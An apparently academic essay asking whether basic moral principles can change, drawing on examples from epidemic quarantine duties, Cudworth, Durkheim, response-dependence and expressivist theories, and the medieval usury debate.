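# Can basic moral principles change over time?

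## What would it mean for a basic moral principle to change?

A moral principle is a general claim about how people ought to act, for instance that they should keep their promises or help a stranger in danger when they can easily do so. Moral philosophers have often written as though the true principles hold for all time. Kant thought moral obligations followed from the structure of rationality. The utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick derived them from a principle of maximizing happiness, which would have applied to Socrates' contemporaries as much as to anyone alive now. The essay *Do norms and moral attitudes change over generations?* (2021), which sketches this history, rejects the idea of timeless principles as unbelievable, arguing that human beings create their values and norms in concrete social circumstances.

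There are obvious reasons to think that morality changes, and obvious reasons to think that it does not. Nobody could break a promise in a world without the practice of promising, or steal in a world without property. What parents owe their children, and grown children their parents, depends on what families are like and on who else is around to help. Even the wrongness of harming people is connected to the fact that they can bleed, starve and catch diseases. Since people have not always lived as they do now, it would be odd if morality had never changed. But a borrower who would rather keep the money still owes it, and so does a whole town of such borrowers. Since wishing does not cancel a debt, it is tempting to conclude that morality does not change when we do.

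Whether these two thoughts really collide depends on what "change" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

### Beliefs, duties and principles

Many societies once accepted slavery, and hardly anyone now defends it. This is a change in moral belief, meaning what a person or society takes to be right or wrong, and customs usually change with it. The change in belief does not by itself settle whether slavery was ever permissible. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *Relativism*, draws a comparison with astronomy. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat and the sun goes round it, and others that the earth is round and goes round the sun, but nobody infers that the earth's shape varied between societies.

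A relativist, who holds that moral claims are true only relative to a society or bind only where a society accepts them, might think of morality as being like grammar. The rules of a grammar change when enough speakers change their habits, so that a form that began as a mistake ends up correct. Similarly, as Kagan notes, on the relativist view a reformer who condemns slavery in a society that accepts it starts out saying something false and makes it true by winning enough people over. But this view requires a further claim about what moral facts consist in, which a shift of opinion does not establish.

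Changes in what people really ought to do are a different matter, and most are ordinary. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives the example of Jack, who owes George ten dollars because he borrowed it, and Mary, who borrowed nothing and owes George nothing. Similarly, Jack must drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France. If France moved its traffic to the left, Mary would then have a duty to drive on the left. These are derived duties, which follow from a more basic principle together with facts about the circumstances. Harman thinks many differences in what people owe under local customs of property, politeness and family responsibility may have the same structure.

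Changed moral beliefs are easy to confuse with changed duties because both can depend on the same facts. Suppose two societies agree about what justifies punishment, but one thinks that the death penalty deters crime and the other does not. They will probably disagree about whether executions are right, and this moral disagreement will rest on a factual one. If executions actually deter crime in one society but not in the other, the two may differ in what they ought to do, whatever anyone believes. Kagan uses both cases to show that a difference in practice reveals little about the underlying principles.

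A basic moral principle is one that does not rest on any further moral principle. Such a principle would change if it began to hold or stopped holding. The claim that human beings create their norms does not settle whether this happens. People clearly create customs, and those customs give them new duties, but it is a separate question whether people also create the principles that turn a custom into a duty.

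### A duty that comes and goes with an epidemic

Normally, most people are free to leave the house when they like. During an outbreak of a dangerous disease, someone who might be carrying it can have a duty to stay at home, and that duty ends when the danger passes. A moral rule seems to have come into force and then expired.

*Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* (Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) shows how a duty to stay at home during an outbreak could come from a general duty of easy rescue. Under this general duty, a person ought to do something if the burden on them, including any foreseeable risk of death or serious disability, is small enough to be reasonably bearable, and the benefit to others is large relative to that burden. In Peter Singer's familiar example, a passer-by ought to save a drowning child even though it means getting their clothes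 muddy. Likewise, if staying at home is bearable for someone and would spare others a grave harm, they have a duty to stay at home. Before and after the outbreak, staying at home protects nobody, so there is no duty to do it, but the duty of easy rescue holds throughout.

How much quarantine burdens people can also change. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–15, many quarantined families in West Africa lost their livelihoods, and a survey by the World Health Organization and Liberia's health ministry found that many received no food supplies. Giubilini and colleagues conclude that the principle of easy rescue did not oblige people to submit to quarantine on those terms, however much good it did, though the state might have been justified in imposing it on other grounds. In Sierra Leone, the authorities sealed off Sella Kafta, a village of 1,000 people, for three weeks after one woman died.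 Outside organizations brought food, water and solar-powered telephones and kept the crops from rotting. Help of that kind can turn quarantine into something people have a duty to accept. Giubilini and colleagues even argue that a state should provide such help where it can, in order to create the duty. People can therefore create a derived duty deliberately without changing any moral principle.

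The duty to get vaccinated can also weaken or end while the concern with harm behind it stays the same. In *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation*, Bullen, Heriot and Jamrozik (2023) treat reducing harm to others as the main source of such duties and ask what happens to them as a disease becomes rarer. If the duty is to help eliminate the disease, it may end once the disease is gone worldwide, as with smallpox. If its strength depends on the risk that an unprotected person poses to others, it weakens gradually as that risk falls.

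Some would base the duty to stay at home on a principle other than rescue. *Balancing the duty to treat with the duty to family* starts from the wrongness of negligently harming others and infers that a pandemic obliges health workers to take more burdensome precautions than usual. The Conversation's *Coronavirus do we have a moral duty not to get sick* draws on the medical maxim "first do no harm" and on Cicero. The choice of principle may affect how much hardship a person has to accept, but on any of these accounts the principle stays the same while the facts change.

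The epidemic would involve a change in basic principles only if something much stranger happened. Suppose the duty of easy rescue is basic, and that it stopped holding halfway through the outbreak. The disease would be as deadly as the week before, and staying at home would be as bearable and protect as many people, yet nobody would have a duty to stay there, and no other moral principle would account for the difference.

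### What makes a principle basic

Harman calls a moral demand on a person "ultimate" if no further moral demand on that person, given their situation, accounts for it. "Basic" has the same meaning here but applies to principles, so a basic principle is a true moral principle that does not hold because of any further moral principle.

A moral principle can be general without being basic. "Drive on the side of the road that law and custom designate" applies to every driver in every country and mentions no one by name, but it presumably rests on the principle that people should not endanger one another. "Everyone should have a smallpox vaccination" was about as general as a rule can be, and it lapsed. Harman offers the principle that one should pay one's debts as a possible ultimate demand, but someone could reasonably suspect that it rests on a principle about keeping one's word.

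A rule can hold while the duties under it come and go, and still not be basic. Pogge, writing about the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, distinguishes facts that figure in a principle's content from facts that must obtain for the principle to apply at all. Disease is part of the content of the rule "if you may be carrying a deadly disease, and staying at home is bearable, stay at home." One could say that this rule holds even in healthy years, when nobody has a duty to stay at home. But it still holds because of something else, such as a duty of easy rescue, so it is not basic. Cohen claims that fundamental principles do not owe their truth to facts. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, observes that even if Cohen is right, there may be principles that do not depend on facts but are not fundamental, because other principles justify them.

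With this in hand the title question can take a more precise form. Harman built a formula for comparing two people, to say what it would be for them to live under different moralities at the deepest level. It works equally well for two times. There has been a change at the deepest level if, for some moral demand D:

1. people at the earlier time are subject to D;
2. people at the later time are not subject to D;
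3. people at the later time are subject to some moral demands;
4. there is no demand, binding on people at both times, that accounts for (1) and (2) given the differences in their circumstances.

The same definition covers a demand that begins rather than ends if "earlier" and "later" are swapped. Clause 3 is needed because some human beings, such as infants, may be subject to no moral demands. Without it, a plague that spared only infants would count as a change in basic moral principle. Clause 4 matters most, and it is the only one the epidemic fails to satisfy, because people are required to carry out easy rescues before, during and after the epidemic.

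Another advantage of the formula is that it doesn't assume there are any basic principles. Harman thinks one could hold that every demand rests on a more fundamental one, without end. On that view no principle is basic, so no basic principle can change. Clause 4 could still be true if the chain of demands behind one age's duties shared no demand with the chain behind another's.

### Four properties that people run together

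When philosophers call morality objective, absolute or eternal, they may have any of several things in mind.

A demand is independent of wants when it does not lapse just because people would rather it did. This is a fairly modest property. Wants can still matter as facts about a case, since how miserable confinement makes someone is part of the harm it does. Nor does the demand have to be completely independent of minds. As Kagan remarks, what is in fashion depends entirely on people's tastes, and yet there are right and wrong answers about it. A man cannot make his trousers fashionable by wishing they were. A demand might likewise depend on what people think and do without lapsing whenever they would like to be rid of it.

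A principle is unchanging if, when it holds at any time, it holds at all times. This differs from being independent of what people want, as Kagan's remarks about diet help to show. A person with a calcium shortage should eat plenty of dairy products even if they dislike cheese, but the advice no longer applies once the shortage is over. The advice is therefore independent of wants but can change. Because it is about food and derived from something more basic, it is not evidence that basic moral principles change, and shows only that the two properties have different definitions.

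A principle is universal if it holds for everyone, but one described as "valid at all places and at all times" is also unchanging. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) argues that certain values, among them the kinds of excellence special to opera, came into existence with particular social practices, and that such a value, once it exists, "bears on everything, without restriction." If he is right, a value can be universal and have a beginning. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of another of his books, *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, sets out a thinner sense of the word, in which a property is universal if one can specify it without naming any particular thing and if it could in principle have instances at any place and time. A property can be universal in this sense even if a principle about its instances does not hold at every time.

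Finally, a principle is necessary if it holds in every possible situation, including those that never arise. Kagan imagines that relativism is true and that every society that ever exists happens to accept the same moral code. The code's principles would then hold for everyone, at every time when there are societies, but they would be contingent rather than necessary, because some society could have accepted a different code.

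### What each answer commits a person to

Anyone who says that basic principles can change must accept that some case could satisfy all four clauses of the formula. One such case would be enough, even if the rest of morality were fixed. If a basic prohibition began to hold in some century, people who did the forbidden thing earlier did not violate it, though they may have violated something else. According to Raz (2017), in *Can Moral Principles Change?*, the main argument against change is that moral considerations are intelligible, so it must be possible to explain them, and any explanation of why a principle holds presupposes a basic principle that already held. A defender of change must either show how a basic change could be explained or accept that some moral changes have no explanation. Raz keeps the claim about intelligibility and denies that it makes basic change impossible. A defender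 need not say, however, that a society's approval makes things right, or that a principle lapses when people tire of it.

Someone who thinks basic moral principles cannot change has to say of every apparent change either that only beliefs or customs changed, or that duties changed because circumstances did. Each real change in duty then requires a principle that bound people both before and after it, perhaps one that nobody at the time had thought of. For example, the principle that made the first promises binding would have held before anyone made a promise. This view is compatible with duties varying enormously from one century to the next, with nearly everyone having been wrong about the basic principles so far, and with those principles being contingent.

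Both answers can also be reached too quickly. The examples of slavery and quarantine don't by themselves establish a "yes", because they show only a change in belief or in derived duties. A quick "no" comes from building permanence into the word "moral", so that whatever changes at the deepest level doesn't count as a moral principle. Kagan describes people who in this way treat universality, or even necessity, as part of morality's "job description", and he sees little point in arguing over whether they have the word right. If the things that guide our conduct and give us reasons could change at the most basic level, most people would want to know it, whether or not those things were called "moral".

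## Does independence from our wants make morality unchanging?

The idea that morality cannot change because wishing does not alter it is old. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Protagoras's followers and many others hold that whatever a city decrees to be just really is just, but only while the decree stands. On their view, morality depends on what people decide and changes when they change their minds. The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth denied both claims. He died in 1688, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth*, his main work on the subject was published only in 1731.

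### Cudworth on what a command can do

In *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, Cudworth (1731) was responding to two groups of recent opponents. Hobbes had written that no law can be unjust. Some theologians, following Ockham, held that an act is evil only because God forbids it, and a few accepted that God could therefore make lying or perjury right by commanding it.

These opponents could appeal to the fact that commands seem to work. Suppose a lawful ruler orders every household to keep a lamp burning at the door. Nobody had a duty to do this yesterday, and everybody has one today, so the ruler's will seems to have made a duty out of nothing. Cudworth's reply goes roughly as follows:

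1. When rulers issue a command, they tell people to do something. They don't tell people to have a duty to do it.
2. Suppose a ruler tries to supply the duty with an extra law, which requires people to obey him. Either they already had a duty to obey him or they did not.
3. If they did, the extra law adds nothing.
4. If they did not, the extra law doesn't bind them either, because it is one more command from someone they have no duty to obey.
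5. A ruler therefore cannot create the duty to obey him by commanding it. If his orders give people duties, they must already have had a duty to obey.
6. The same is true of God. Unless it was already right for creatures to obey God, God's bare will could not oblige them to do anything.

Cudworth adds that a stranger can will something as firmly as a king does, but nobody has to obey the stranger. Even a king's orders stop binding when he goes beyond his authority. Something other than the will behind an order must therefore make it binding. Cudworth also argues that a person's words cannot create a duty by themselves, and that a promise binds only because people ought to keep faith.

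Cudworth still allows derived duties to come and go. He says that an act indifferent in itself, such as lighting a lamp, becomes obligatory "for the time" when it is commanded, and that the commander only gives a particular shape to a general duty that people had all along.

This argument is hard to resist when applied to commands. If a ruler's authority comes from his power or his subjects' consent, then people must already have a duty to obey the powerful or keep their agreements, and no ruler enacted that duty. G. A. Cohen's argument that principles never rest on facts alone has a similar structure.

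But Cudworth's argument shows only that the duty to obey comes before the commands in the order of explanation. The duty could still have begun at one date and end at another. A mother, for example, cannot create her young son's duty to obey her by ordering him to obey, for exactly the reasons in steps 1 to 5. His duty no doubt derives from something more basic, such as what children need, but it is independent of her will and of his own, and it still ends when he grows up.

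Cudworth relies on a different argument for the permanence of morality. He says that things are what they are by their natures, as white things are white by whiteness. Even God could not make a plane triangle whose angles did not add up to two right angles, because that would be a contradiction. Similarly, no will can make an act just unless the act has the nature of justice, and that nature is fixed.

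One can accept all this and still doubt that the principles of justice are fixed. A capital city is by nature a seat of government, and presumably always will be. Yet Bonn was once West Germany's capital, and Germany's capital is now Berlin. The nature of a capital does not settle which cities are capitals at a given time. In the same way, what it is for an act to be wrong could stay constant while the kinds of act that are wrong changed. Cudworth needs the duty to keep faith to follow from the nature of justice, as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from the nature of a triangle. Bonn's status as a capital did not follow from the nature of a capital in this way. Cudworth says that natural justice obliges people to keep faith "absolutely", but a defender of change would dispute that claim.

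### Independent of whose wants?

Part of the trouble is that "independent of what we want" can mean several things, and they differ in how much change they allow.

The weakest kind of independence is independence from one person's wants. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) recounts two examples from the philosopher Philippa Foot. If a man wants to go home, he should catch the noon train, but if he stops wanting to go home, it is no longer true that he should catch it. But etiquette requires people to answer a letter written in the third person in the third person, and someone who answers in the first person has broken the rule even if he doesn't care about etiquette.

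A rule may also be independent of what a whole group wants. Berman (2024), in *How Practices Make Principles and How Principles Make Rules*, mentions the common norm among students against volunteering to answer the teacher's questions. Every student in a class might wish the norm would disappear, yet still expect the others to sneer at anyone who raises a hand. Berman notes that a norm can survive even if everyone in the group secretly flouts it, provided that they keep urging one another to comply and criticizing lapses. Such a norm depends on what the group treats as acceptable, even though it doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

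Even accepted opinion does not determine what is good for a person's health. Doctors bled patients for centuries, and their confidence in the treatment did not make it any better for the patients. But what is good for people's health does depend on human nature. People need vitamin C in their food because their bodies cannot make it, whereas most other mammals make their own. If humans regained this ability, they would no longer need the vitamin in their diet, whatever they or their doctors thought.

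Many people believe that morality is independent of opinion in this way. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, takes it to be part of our notion of morality that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. This goes further than saying that a debtor's wishes don't cancel a debt. But morality could still depend on human nature, and some principles may hold only because of conditions that every human society shares. Cudworth himself traced obligation to the "Intellectual Nature" of the person under it, so his morality depends on the kind of beings people are, though not on anything they choose.

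The following table sorts examples by whether they depend on wants, either one person's or everyone's, and by whether they change. Most of the examples come from outside morality, so that their placement doesn't depend on anyone's view of morality.

| | Changes | Does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of wants** | What a person's health requires: a patient with a bacterial infection may need an antibiotic, and no longer needs it after recovering | The angles of a plane triangle add up to two right angles |
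| **Dependent on wants** | Which train a traveller should catch: the noon train, until he stops wanting to go home | Which present would have pleased Anna most on her tenth birthday: only what she wanted that day counts, whatever she wants later |

A patient's need for an antibiotic, like the need for dairy products during a calcium shortage, can end without any change in what people want. So even if basic moral principles don't depend on our wants, it doesn't follow that they can't change. That conclusion also requires that nothing besides our wants could change them, which may be true but needs its own argument.

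The reverse inference also fails, because something can depend entirely on a want and still never change. Anna's birthday present is an example, if the want that matters is the one she had on a particular day. Descartes held a similar view about God's will. As Cudworth quotes him, God freely decided what would be good and what would be true of triangles, and these truths are "immutable and eternal" because God willed them to be. Descartes compared them to the fates in poets' stories, which Jupiter laid down and then bound himself to preserve.

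Cudworth called this a "pitiful Evasion" that makes the truths changeable in their own nature. If they depended on an arbitrary will, he thought, they might hold only for a while. He is right that nothing would guarantee their permanence. Even if Jupiter bound himself, that would be no guarantee unless he already had a reason to honour such commitments, as Cudworth himself argues about promises. But something can last forever without a guarantee. If God decided once about triangles and never reconsidered, the truths of geometry would depend on his will and still always hold.

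### Durkheim's moral facts

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that morality was independent of the individual and could also change. In *Détermination du fait moral* (1906), he asked what distinguishes moral rules from others, and answered that they have a special authority and that people obey them because of that authority. He believed he had reached something close to Kant's notion of duty by purely empirical means, though he denied that duty was the whole of morality.

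Unlike Kant, Durkheim did not think that reason gave everyone the same rules. Lukes (1974) writes in *Relativism: Cognitive and Moral* that Durkheim saw a morality as a set of ideals and imperatives that a society gives its members, and that belongs to a certain type of society at a certain stage of development. A child is born into a morality much as it is born into a language. The rules exist before the child does, and they remain even if the child grows up to dislike them.

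Durkheim also argues, in the extract *Durkheim on How to Explain Society*, that showing what a social institution is useful for does not explain how it came to exist, because wanting or needing it is not enough to produce it. One of his examples is a rule of Roman family law that survived while its purpose changed. If moral rules are like this, even a whole society cannot change them just by wishing to, at least for a time, yet they differ from one type of society to another. On this view, morality belongs in the same cell of the table as a patient's need for an antibiotic.

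A moral rule could be independent of each person's attitudes and still depend on the attitudes people share. Word meanings are like this, since speakers often change them together even though no single speaker can. If morality were independent only of each person separately, a society that came to enjoy cruelty might be able to make cruelty permissible by collectively changing its attitudes. People mean to rule this out when they say that slavery would be wrong even if everyone accepted it.

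A rule that comes from outside a person and is hard to escape does not, by itself, create a genuine duty to follow it. Berman's example is the norms in Mali that direct parents to have their daughters' genitals cut. These norms exist because of what people there do and think, and a mother who hates the practice still has to reckon with them. As Berman says, it does not follow that she really ought to comply. The same is true of etiquette and the silent classroom, where the stakes are lower.

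Durkheim could reply that a society's morality is not just whatever its members approve of. On Lukes's account, individuals can grasp Durkheim's moral facts more or less adequately. Durkheim thought, for instance, that Socrates understood the morality suited to the Athens of his day better than the judges who condemned him. A society's members can then be mistaken about morality, because the standard is what suits their type of society.

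This is a better view, but it makes it less clear that any basic principle changes. Perhaps people should live by the morality that suits their society because they ought to support the arrangements on which their common life depends. If so, that principle might apply to both Athens and modern France, and their rules would differ because their circumstances do. Lukes distinguishes relativism from the ordinary view that an act can be wrong in some circumstances and right in others, and the variation Durkheim describes might be only of this ordinary kind. If no such principle justifies the rules, Durkheim still has to explain why people have a duty to follow the rules that suit their society.

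### Judging by people's responses

Some philosophers tie morality to human attitudes without letting it follow whatever people happen to think. They say that an act is wrong if suitable people, thinking about it in suitable conditions, would disapprove of it. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general form:

*An act is wrong = any being of sort B who considered the act under conditions C would disapprove of it.*

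This is a response-dependent account of wrongness. Versions of it differ in how they fill in B and C. For instance, B might be all human beings, and C might require them to be calm and well informed. As Vallentyne says, such accounts are attractive partly because they ground morality in the attitudes of creatures with minds while allowing that everyone might be mistaken. For example, a whole society can approve of slavery because its members have never thought clearly about what it is like to be a slave.

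A response-dependence theory of the sort Koons (2003) attacks in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* must say that cruelty is wrong because good judges would disapprove of it. Koons points out that even people who reject these theories can agree that good judges would disapprove of cruelty, because they think good judges notice that it is wrong.

Suppose that calm and well-informed people now disapprove of tormenting a captive for fun, but that by 2500 a change in the atmosphere has altered the human temperament, and calm and well-informed people find it delightful. In that year a crowd torments a captive, who suffers as much as anyone would today.

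On one version of the theory, we judge each act by the responses of people in the agent's own society at the time. The crowd then does nothing wrong, although people who did the same thing today would be acting wrongly. Vallentyne says this verdict strikes us as crazy. If the account is right, a prohibition on cruelty has ended, and nothing about the victim's situation explains why. One could say that everyone, then and now, faces a further demand not to do what people of their own time would disapprove of. But the theory was supposed to explain what wrongness is, and it is not obvious that it also imposes such a moral demand.

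A theorist might instead ask how the people of 2500 would respond if they were rational and benevolent, not just well informed. This makes a cruel verdict less likely. But if we stipulate enough benevolence to guarantee that they would condemn the crowd, the guarantee comes from our stipulation and hardly depends on what the people of 2500 are actually like.

The other main remedy is to rigidify the standard, which means fixing it by the responses people actually have now and applying it to acts at every time. People now would disapprove of what the crowd does in 2500, so the crowd acts wrongly, however much everyone there enjoys it. Vallentyne compares this to how the word "water" might work. We could use the liquid in our rivers to pick out a chemical structure, H2O, and then say that only stuff with that structure is water. If some other liquid filled the rivers in 2500, it would not be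 water in our sense. Similarly, a change in temperament would not make cruelty permissible in our sense of "permissible".

A rigidified standard depends only on people's attitudes at a particular time, so later changes in attitude don't affect it. This seems to let response-dependence theorists hold that morality is both made by human beings and unchanging.

### What the later people would say

But the people of 2500 can rigidify too. Suppose one of them says, "It isn't wrong to torment captives for fun." On the version of the theory that Vallentyne calls speaker-indexed, a claim's truth depends on how the speaker's society would respond at the time of speaking. Her claim is therefore true of our time as well as hers, and she can add that we were squeamish about a harmless amusement. We also speak truly when we call the crowd's behaviour wrong, because our responses fix what we mean.

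Rigidifying therefore keeps the verdict constant for any one speaker but not between speakers at different times. On this account, we and the people of 2500 can both be right even when we seem to disagree, just as someone in Paris can truly say "It's raining here" while someone in Tokyo truly says "It isn't raining here." This won't do much to reassure anyone who worried that a change in human sentiment might make cruelty acceptable.

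Insisting that our responses are the ones that count does not help, because the people of 2500 will say the same about theirs, and the theory gives neither side a reason to defer to the other. Koons quotes David Lewis's complaint that rigidifying makes the worry harder to put into words but does not remove it. In his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Lewis defines values as what we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He also asks, "Who are 'we'?", and the example of the crowd shows how much depends on the answer.

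Koons points out that our moral commitments influence how we would respond to things, even under ideal conditions. Someone committed to animal rights might condemn the painless killing of animals for food, while someone else with the same information and an equally vivid imagination might not. Koons calls the idea that people have a set of dispositions untouched by upbringing or moral belief "the myth of the innocent disposition". If he is right, even the responses people have now may not provide a single standard to hold fixed.

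A natural reply to the people of 2500 is that their amusement is wrong because the captive is in agony. That seems a much better reason than the fact that people in our century would dislike it. But if the agony makes the act wrong, our disapproval seems to play no part in making it wrong. Vallentyne reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. On a rigid account, if our present responses pick out some feature of acts, such as causing needless pain, then wrongness is that feature, just as water is H2O. Our responses help us identify the feature, but it would be the same feature if nobody responded to it. He concludes that rigid accounts are forms of objectivism, on which wrongness does not depend on people's responses. He treats two properties as identical if they necessarily go together, so a philosopher who distinguishes properties more finely could resist his argument. But resisting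 it would not answer the people of 2500, who would still have a rigid standard of their own.

Another view is that an act is wrong if it *merits* disapproval, whether or not anyone would actually disapprove. As Koons observes, slavery would then always have merited outrage, even when most people could not feel any. The crowd's enjoyment would also be irrelevant. But "merits" is itself a normative word. To say that the crowd's cruelty merits disapproval is to make a claim about what cruelty deserves, and one can still ask whether what acts deserve could change.

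### Independence as a moral claim

Expressivists hold that when people call an act wrong, they express disapproval, or some similar attitude, rather than report that anybody has it. Expressivists therefore do not define wrongness by anyone's responses. On this view, "Torture is wrong" does not describe the speaker in the way that "I disapprove of torture" does. People can still deny that torture is wrong, argue for it or put it after an "if", just as they can with a statement of fact. Smith and colleagues mention the "quasi-realism" of the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who tries to explain how judgments that don't express beliefs can have these features.

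In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn also applies this approach to the independence of morality from our attitudes. Suppose someone says that it would be all right to kick dogs if people felt differently about it. Blackburn treats this as a moral opinion, although it sounds like a theory about the nature of morality. He considers it a nasty opinion because the speaker is prepared to let whether kicking a dog is all right depend on how people feel about it. Those of us who object to kicking dogs generally do so because it hurts the dog, and it would still hurt the dog if everyone approved. So when we say that cruelty would be wrong even if we all came to like it, we express our disapproval of cruelty in that situation too.

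On this reading, the people of 2500 really do disagree with us, because they favour what the crowd does and we oppose it. The meaning of "wrong" doesn't make both sides right. We can say they are mistaken and give the captive's agony as our reason.

Critics may find this answer unsatisfying. They asked whether morality is in fact independent of human attitudes, and the expressivist responds by expressing another attitude. The people of 2500 could likewise tell us that the wrongness of sparing captives doesn't depend on our feelings. An expressivist can reply that there is no neutral position from which to settle the matter, and that defenders of other theories couldn't persuade a crowd that enjoys cruelty either. The point about persuasion is fair, but it doesn't answer the critics' question about what makes one side right.

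Even if expressivism is true, the claim that morality is independent of our wants differs from the claim that it is unchanging. "Cruelty has always been wrong and always will be" would express disapproval of cruelty at any date. Someone who holds this view of cruelty could also think that people once had a basic duty to side with their kin in a quarrel, that they no longer have it, and that nobody's wishes made it begin or end. These views are consistent, whether or not they are right. But anyone who holds them should be able to explain what did make the duty begin and end, and the obvious place to look is how people's lives together have changed.

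## How can new social conditions change our duties while the principles stay the same?

The usual way to combine changing duties with unchanging principles is to treat the principles as conditional. A conditional principle has the form "whenever C holds, do A", where C is some condition and A is some action. Such a principle can hold at every time even though C comes and goes. A particular duty then follows from an argument with two premises:

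1. Whenever C holds, people ought to do A.
2. C holds now.
3. Therefore, people now ought to do A.

The truth of Premise 1 does not change over time. Premise 2 is an ordinary claim about the world, so it can be true at one time and false at another. If Premise 2 becomes false, people no longer have the duty, or at least not for this reason.

The form by itself is too easy to satisfy. "Before 1800, fight anyone who insults you; from 1800 onwards, take him to court" could also hold at all times, but anyone who accepted it would have to say why 1800 mattered. Perhaps the courts began to punish slander that year, so people no longer needed duels to protect their reputations. In that case the duty depends on whether the courts offer protection, not on the date. The reconciliation explains something only if C affects whether people have a reason to do A. This leaves open whether a fixed principle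 of this kind explains every real change in duty.

### Four ways a duty can change

Suppose the people of a riverside village always have a duty to do their share to protect one another from serious danger. When people upstream cut down the forest, the river begins to flood every spring, and each healthy villager acquires a duty to help pile up sandbags. That duty ends if a dam stops the floods, much as the duty to stay at home began and ended with the epidemic.

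Suppose instead that the village buys pumps, and people can now do more good by running them than by carrying sandbags. The required action has changed, but the villagers had a duty to help keep the water out all along. That duty explains why they had to carry sandbags one year and run pumps the next. Saying only that a duty about sandbags lapsed and a duty about pumps began would leave out this explanation.

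Finally, the village might set up a flood fund, with a yearly contribution from every household. A villager can now have a duty to contribute, which was impossible before the fund existed. People could have piled up sandbags in the dry years, though it would have been pointless, but without a fund, nothing they did could have counted as paying a contribution or evading one.

Duties that depend on an institution are harder to reconcile with fixed principles than the others are. "Whenever there is a flood fund, pay your contribution" has the right form for a fixed principle, but if it is basic, then presumably so are countless principles about institutions that nobody has invented yet. The fixed principle is more plausibly a general one, such as that people who benefit from a fair scheme should bear their share of its costs.

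### A loan of 100

Medieval theologians condemned charging for a loan as the sin of usury, whereas most people today see nothing wrong with a bank loan at a modest interest rate. The same principle could support both attitudes: a lender may ask for no more than the sum lent plus whatever else the lender loses by lending it.

In a society where spare money would otherwise sit in a chest, lending 100 for a year costs the owner nothing, so the lender may ask for only 100 back. Asking for 105 would be taking 5 for nothing. In a society where the owner would have earned 5 by putting the money into trade, the lender may ask for 105. Asking for 108 is wrong in both societies. If the first society turns into the second, lenders may start charging interest and borrowers can acquire a duty to pay it, but the principle that lenders may recover only what a loan costs them stays the same.

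The condition applies to the individual lender, not to his era. Even in a busy commercial city, a lender who would have left the money in the chest may ask for only 100 back. The timing of the payment matters too. If the borrower must pay the 5 on the first day, the lender is doing without only 95, which would have earned 4.75 in trade, so a charge of 5 is more than the loan cost him.

### The actual debate about usury

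The history is more complicated than this, because *Aquinas on Usury*, an extract from the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, does not mention the lender's costs. In its argument, people use wine by drinking it, so someone who charged once for the wine and again for its use would be selling the same thing twice. People use money by spending it, so a lender who asks for the sum back and also charges for its use does the same wrong. But the owner of a house may charge rent, because a tenant can live in the house and then return it.

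Aquinas allowed a lender to arrange compensation for losing something he ought to have, but not for profit he might have made, because a person should not sell what he does not yet have and may in many ways be prevented from getting. Joseph Rickaby, the Jesuit who translated the text in 1892, added in a note that this applied "in the thirteenth century". He reconciled the rule with modern lending on the ground that, in the modern commercial world, he thought a lender really does give up a gain and may charge for it.

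However, Aquinas knew that money could earn a profit. In the same article he says that someone who puts money into a partnership with a merchant may take a share of the proceeds, because the money remains his and he bears the risk. So someone with money to spare in Aquinas's day could already choose between lending it and investing it. A defender of Rickaby could reply that what matters is how safe the profit is, and that trade had become fairly safe by 1892. This fits Aquinas's remark about being prevented from gaining, but whether a profit is safe is a different condition from whether money can earn one at all.

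Aquinas also seems to have held more than one view about compensating lenders. *Usury and Interest* (Advent 2024) cites a passage in another work, *De malo*, where he says that a lender who is repaid on time can claim nothing for losses he suffered in the meantime, because he should have taken precautions. Advent imagines a man who needs an operation that will cost far more if he waits a year, and who lends his savings to someone who will die without surgery within six months. Under the rule in *De malo*, it would be unjust for him to ask the borrower to cover the extra cost, even though he would be entitled to it under the principle that a lender may recover what the loan cost him. Yet elsewhere in the *Summa* Aquinas says that someone who prevents another person from getting what he was on the way to getting, for instance by stealing seed sown in a field, owes him some compensation, though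 less than the full value of the crop. On that reasoning, a lender who gave up an uncertain profit of 5 to lend 100 might be justified in asking for, say, 103 back.

Later theologians broadened the idea of what a lender gives up. According to Advent, Alphonsus Liguori held in the eighteenth century that even a man who is only considering an investment can charge for giving up the chance, just as someone unsure whether to go fishing tomorrow could ask for payment for agreeing not to go. Even a professional lender could charge if he would have gone into some honest business instead. Someone who would otherwise have locked his money away could charge nothing, however many good investments were available. In 1903 Jozef-Ernest van Roey, who later became a cardinal, argued that in a modern capitalist economy anyone who intends to profit justly can claim this kind of compensation.

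Van Roey's argument appeals to a change in circumstances, but Liguori's is largely about what counts as a loss, and so about how to understand the principle. It is therefore hard to say how much lenders' duties changed and how much people's beliefs did. If a merchant in 1270 really gave up a safe profit of 5 by lending 100, the cost principle already entitled him to 105. In that case, the people who condemned him were mistaken, and no duty lapsed when later generations stopped condemning such merchants.

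### What Aristotle and Aquinas thought could change

Aristotle distinguished natural justice from legal justice long before the usury debate. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that natural justice has the same force everywhere and does not depend on what people think. Legal justice concerns matters that make no difference until someone lays down a rule, such as whether to sacrifice a goat or two sheep. Some of his contemporaries argued that all justice is legal, because what is natural never changes. They pointed out that fire burns the same way in Greece and Persia, while ideas of justice vary. Aristotle replies that among human beings some things are just by nature, "yet all of it is changeable." He gives the example of the right hand, which is naturally stronger, although anyone could become ambidextrous. He therefore accepts that justice can be independent of opinion and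 still change.

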